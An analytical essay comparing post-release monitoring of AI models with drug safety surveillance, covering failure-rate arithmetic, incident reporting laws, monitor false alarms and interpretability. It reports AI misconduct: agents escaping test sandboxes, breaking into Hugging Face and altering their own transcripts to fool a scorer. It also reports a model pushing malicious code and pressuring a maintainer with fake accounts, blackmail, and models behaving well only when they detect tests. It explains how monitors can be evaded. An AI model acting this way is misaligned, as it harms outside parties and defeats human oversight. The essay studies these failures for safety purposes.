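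Internal measurements may have a clearer advantage when bad behaviour is still too rare to show up in tests. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the toxic persona feature became more active in some models when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models gave no misaligned answers in tests. By the rule of three, a clean result on 1,000 answers is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. A model answering a million similar questions a day could therefore give up to 3,000 bad answers daily. Internal measurements could help warn of such failures, but OpenAI knew which feature to watch only because it had already studied models that misbehaved openly.

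Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and from it could predict how well aligned the answers would be after it. These researchers too were causing a failure they already knew about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a case in which evidence came from both the model's behaviour and its internals. During safety tests, including some in extreme scenarios, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, which raised doubts about its good results. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This was evidence that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, including when it did not mention doing so.

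### Routes, delays and explanations

| Case | How people found it | Delay before discovery | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Users | Days after launch | Partial, within two weeks |
| Odd tokens, 2023 | Interpretability | More than two years after GPT-3's release | Likely cause found within weeks |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Users, after some testers had doubts | About three days | Provisional, eight days after release began |
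| Claude quality bugs, 2025 | Users | Up to several weeks | Complete, within weeks |
| Blackmail by Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Experiment | Found before release | Proposed about a year later |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Experiment, by accident | Does not apply | Internal feature found four months after publication |
| Hacking incidents, 2026 | Search of company records | About seven months for the oldest | Revised after six weeks, no root cause found |
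| False police tip, 2026 | Search of company records | 72 days | Not established |

Users found problems fastest when the failure was obvious and affected many of them at once. The two cases from 2026 took longer to find, partly because the people affected could not tell that an AI model was the cause.

Eight cases are too few to estimate how often each route succeeds, and they are not a random sample. Most are known only because a developer investigated its own model and chose to publish. Anthropic accounts for half of the cases, perhaps only because it discloses more than its competitors. OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. The recorded delays are biased downwards because they exclude failures that nobody has found yet.

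## What the drug record suggests for monitoring AI after release

Drug regulators have spent sixty years learning to notice harms in products already on sale, and some researchers want AI developers to borrow their methods. In 2021 Peter Embi proposed the word *algorithmovigilance* for watching medical algorithms in use, modelled on *pharmacovigilance*, the usual term for drug safety monitoring. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, developed the idea for AI systems in hospitals. They carry over five practices:

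- Study the product after approval. Drug companies send regulators periodic safety updates. Developers would likewise retest a system on later data and at other hospitals, and find out how staff and patients get on with it.
- Collect case reports from anyone who deals with the system, including patients. Each report would record the software version, the hardware and the events that led up to the error.
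- Use a shared vocabulary. Drug regulators code reactions with a common medical dictionary, but two hospitals may describe the same AI error in ways that nobody can match up.
- Test for cause. Where a doctor might stop a drug and give it again, engineers would try to reproduce the error, then remove parts of the system one at a time to see which was responsible.
- Publish the known failures. Each system would come with a leaflet that lists them by seriousness and frequency, and names any groups of patients on whom nobody has tested it.

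These suggestions suit a system that does one job, such as reading eye scans, because a specialist can check whether each answer was right. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, which people use for almost anything. Even the leaflet would need a different frequency scale. In European drug information, a "very rare" reaction affects fewer than 1 user in 10,000. A chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day and failed in 1 of every 10,000 would fail 10,000 times a day.

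Case reporting would probably transfer most easily to AI. Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, and Balendran and colleagues cite an OECD count of 10,196 incidents and hazards since 2014. Like databases of spontaneous drug reports, these collections cannot give failure rates. They also depend on someone recognising that an AI model was involved, which the Philadelphia police could not have done when Claude sent them a false tip.

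### Reporting rules in force

As written, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the system for monitoring drugs. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or policing, must keep collecting data on how the systems perform and must report serious incidents to national regulators. According to TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they must report most incidents within 15 days, widespread violations within two days, and deaths immediately.

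Little of this applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The monitoring and reporting duties cover only high-risk systems, so very probably nobody has to meet them before those dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, attributes the delay to technical standards and assessment bodies that were not ready. Systems for uses such as hiring that are already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). TRENDS Research points out that the Act leaves companies to judge what counts as a substantial modification.

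The duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, were not postponed, according to the National Law Review. Since August 2025 these developers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect the company's premises, order it to keep records and fine it. By contrast, the FDA had no clear authority even to order a safety trial of a marketed drug while Vioxx was on sale.

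In the United States, states impose the reporting duties. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

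These laws set a much higher threshold for reporting than Britain's Yellow Card Scheme did. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably doesn't cover the false police tip or the break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests, which injured nobody. A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. But many of the most useful drug reports described one or two patients and proved nothing. British regulators received them because they had asked doctors to report mere suspicions, which no legislature has yet asked AI users or developers to do.

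### One failure in ten million conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and fails seriously in 1 of every 10 million. If the developer runs 100,000 test conversations before release, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%

If an AI model fails once in 10 million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, 100,000 tests before release will almost certainly miss the failure, yet it will happen about 10 times on the first day. By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing this failure even once.

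Testers need far fewer tests if they know which kind of conversation to test. Suppose the failure happens only in one unusual kind, which makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the model fails in 1% of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 10 million, but 300 tests of that kind would have a 95% chance of revealing the failure. Drug companies benefit similarly from measuring the QT interval instead of waiting for a dangerous heart rhythm. Both methods require someone to have an idea beforehand of what might go wrong.

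After release, the developer could have a second AI model check every conversation. Suppose this monitor catches all 10 failures and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the other conversations. That would produce 100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 false alarms a day, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If a person needed five minutes to review each alarm, the developer would need about 104 people working eight-hour days. Most of the alarms are false because the failure is so rare. If it happened in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

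A slower, more careful check of the flagged conversations can reduce the work. Suppose it keeps 8 of the 10 real failures. Its benefit then depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the monitor.

| | Real failures flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| With a check that clears 99% of false alarms | 8 | 100 | 7% |
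| With a check that clears only half, because the same conversations mislead it | 8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

One or two people could review the 108 alarms in the middle row, but reviewing those in the last row would still take about 50 people. A developer that uses the same model for both steps may well get a result closer to the last row.

Checking only a sample also reduces the work, but finding failures takes longer. If the developer checked 1% of conversations, it would find this failure about once every ten days and would still have 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A ten-day delay is short by the standards of drug safety and may be acceptable for an offensive answer, but it would not be for a failure that could kill someone.

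Anthropic's 2026 search of its own records used two steps like these, but its first step flagged transcripts at nearly 200 times the rate in this example. That left millions of transcripts, too many for people to review, so the search depended on Claude's judgement. A model may be lenient towards reasoning that resembles its own.

### How well developers watch their own models

Most current monitoring is voluntary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates checks that examine a model's work afterwards from measures that can block an action before it happens. Checks made afterwards work like post-marketing surveillance, since they can limit the harm from a repeated failure but can't prevent the first one. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and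 developers often build these monitors from their own models.

Monitoring can detect problems only in the systems it is applied to. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the monitoring it uses on deployed models would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not been running that monitoring on these agents. The finding suggests that the method could have helped if OpenAI had applied it to them, but this is the company's own estimate, made after everyone knew what to look for.

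*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic noticed the gap only later, and then reassessed an earlier judgement about the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Drug reporting systems have failed in equally mundane ways, as when the FDA took nearly five months on average to enter a report in its computer.

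Outside scrutiny has helped to expose such gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed the transcripts of the fourth break-in. Staff found them while gathering records to share with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims, starting with the claim that monitors cover every internal use. Their group has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

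METR has also reviewed Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

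Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring. The review was itself limited, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could veto publication, although they state that it made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions.

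If the reviewers are right about why the risk is low, it may rise as developers release more capable models, which they do every few months. Similarly, a doctor who considers a drug safe only because the dose is small has to reassess it when the dose goes up. Drug regulators can agree on what counts as a heart attack, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. Although companies publish scores on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

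### What logs and replays add

In some ways AI developers are much better placed than drug regulators. The CDC could only estimate that between 1.2 and 4.7 million Americans had taken a form of fenfluramine, but a developer can count its conversations exactly and usually has the text. It can also assign users at random to an old or a new version. Detecting that a drug raised the yearly risk of heart attack from 1% to 1.5% would take a trial with about 7,700 people in each group. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has enough for both groups in about 13 seconds, so its developer could detect the same increase in a new version's rate of bad answers almost at once.

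That is true only if the developer can recognise a bad answer. OpenAI had plenty of data from its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, but it measured whether users liked the answers. Many harms also happen outside the conversation. Researchers could later link Vioxx to heart attacks because users' health records included both their prescriptions and their heart attacks. A chatbot's logs contain what the user and the model wrote, but not whether the user later stopped taking a medicine or lost money on bad advice. Developers therefore have less information about such slow harms than a health insurer does.

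Being able to replay incidents is a clearer advantage for those monitoring AI. A doctor who gives a patient a suspect drug again may injure the patient, and often learns only whether the reaction returns. Engineers can restart a model from any point in a recorded conversation, change one sentence and run it a thousand times without hurting anyone, provided they have cut its access to the outside world. Anthropic did this after the hacking incidents and had to abandon its first explanation, that the models had merely believed the internet was a simulation. Balendran and colleagues also suggest varying the conditions to find similar errors that have not yet happened, which a pharmacologist could hardly do with patients.

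Investigators can run replays only while somebody keeps the model available. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Henry reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. By contrast, pathologists could still examine damaged heart valves years after fen-phen left the market. The AI Office's power to order companies to keep data could help if it also covers models.

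Developers can also undo a release quickly. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day, while Merck took more than four years to withdraw Vioxx after the VIGOR results. But nobody can recall copies of a model that people have downloaded to run on their own computers.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug stays the same molecule while it is on sale, so a report from its first year is still relevant in its tenth. Developers change their models constantly, and TRENDS Research points out that an update can alter a system's behaviour without triggering a new assessment. Evidence about one version may be out of date before anyone has acted on it. Drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn typically stayed on sale for three years after the first report of harm, which is longer than many AI models stay in use. But failures may also persist from one version to the next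 when developers keep the same training methods, much as norfenfluramine made both fenfluramine and benfluorex dangerous. When they do, a record of old failures is a useful list of things to test in the new model.

The scale calculation also treats failures as independent, which is roughly true of bad reactions to a drug. But every copy of a model is identical, so anyone who finds wording that triggers a failure can use it repeatedly and share it with others. A failure that happens in 1 of 10 million ordinary conversations could become common within a day.

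Unlike drugs, AI models may behave differently when they detect a test. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

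If testing missed a harm because the model could tell it was being tested, more tests of the same kind will not help. Even a million clean tests would only limit our estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test. Thalidomide's early trials had a similar gap, since they included no women in early pregnancy. Researchers could in principle have filled that gap by choosing different patients, but AI testers would have to build a test that the model cannot tell from real use, which becomes harder as models improve.

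This strengthens the case for monitoring real use, although a model may interfere with that too. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to alter their own transcripts, on the assumption that a scorer would read them. Henry reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all minor, and that METR could not rule out having missed better attempts. Drug evidence can also be distorted, as when Merck's staff softened a paper on Vioxx, but people do the distorting because a drug cannot alter records itself.

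The most serious objection to learning from drug safety is that its methods depend on people being harmed first. The birth defects caused by thalidomide led to better testing, which benefited the next generation of children, and the damage stopped about eight months after the companies withdrew the drug. But an AI model that helped someone start an epidemic, or that acted to prevent people from shutting it down, might do most of its harm before anyone could respond. Surveillance after release also does little against harms that nobody can see, such as a small bias in the advice given to millions of people. Vioxx nearly escaped notice in this way, even though it was causing heart attacks.

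The drug record is a good guide to AI failures that are frequent enough to study and small enough to survive. For catastrophic failures, the screening that drug companies do before anyone takes a drug is a closer parallel, so it is important to know whether researchers can recognise a dangerous model by examining its internals.

### The case for interpretability

Most monitors read what a model writes, including the reasoning it produces before it acts, so they can't catch a bad plan that the text doesn't mention. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could stop working well as AI develops. There are already signs of this. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems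 without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Interpretability could help because a model's computation happens whether or not the model writes it down. Henry argues, for example, that a model that behaves well only under observation can pass every behavioural test, but would still have to represent somewhere that it was being observed. Anthropic found some evidence for this when suppressing such representations made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in some tests. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says this experiment influenced his view of the field.

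Interpretability can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. In 2023, two researchers noticed odd representations of certain tokens and only then asked the models to repeat them. Such successes may be more common than lists of failures suggest, because a developer that finds a fault in training and fixes it has no incident to report, just as a drug that a company abandons never appears in a count of withdrawals.

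A prediction is also much faster and easier to test in a model than in a drug. Confirming the early suspicion about Vioxx took five years and a trial with thousands of patient-years in each group. If a researcher suspects from a model's internals that it will misbehave in a certain situation, she can test it in that situation the same afternoon. Mechanistic prediction might therefore be more useful for monitoring AI than it was for the three drugs, where people either made no prediction or didn't test it for years.

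Finally, checking a model's internal activity could provide the independent second check needed in the false-alarm calculation. A text monitor and an internal-activity monitor should make different mistakes, so using them together should rule out more false alarms than using two text monitors.

### The case that understanding comes second

The history of drug mechanisms is a reason not to expect too much of interpretability. Three years after fenfluramine was withdrawn, researchers identified 5-HT2B as the receptor through which it damages heart valves. Finding the protein that thalidomide binds took almost 50 years. Screening for 5-HT2B now protects patients, but researchers learned to screen for it only after earlier patients fell ill. Interpretability has mostly followed the same order. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature by studying models that were already misbehaving, and only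 then could watch for it in other models. A catalogue of dangerous features would have the same limitation as a safety panel of 44 proteins, because both cover only the dangers already discovered.

The methods also have trouble with the failures that matter most. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it can measure progress. Henry quotes their judgement that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act on their own and reason at length. The Hugging Face break-in was such a case. Henry searched METR's 91-page account of it, found no mention of interpretability, and concludes that nobody had read the model's internals. That leaves open whether reading them would have helped, but the tools may not have been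 good enough to be worth using.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It aims to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of incidents that have already happened. Understanding will often come after discovery, but it is still worth pursuing because it can show developers which other models and situations to check, much as the 5-HT2B work identified benfluorex and pergolide as drugs to check.

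The comparison with a protein panel is somewhat weaker for the newest tools, which translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, so a reader does not need to know in advance which feature to look for. In principle, they could reveal a problem that nobody had imagined, much as a surgeon who opened a heart for another reason saw a glistening white valve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

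Their translations raise the same difficulties as any other text. Someone has to decide which of 100 million conversations a day deserve attention, and a translation can be wrong in ways that are hard to check, because the tool is most useful when the model's own words offer nothing to compare the translation with. Developers could also make the tools less reliable by using them in training. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a bad thought, the model might learn to have fewer bad thoughts, or to have them in a form that the monitor does not recognise. The same danger applies to monitors that read written reasoning. Drug companies do not face it when they screen for 5-HT2B, because a molecule does not change in response to the test.
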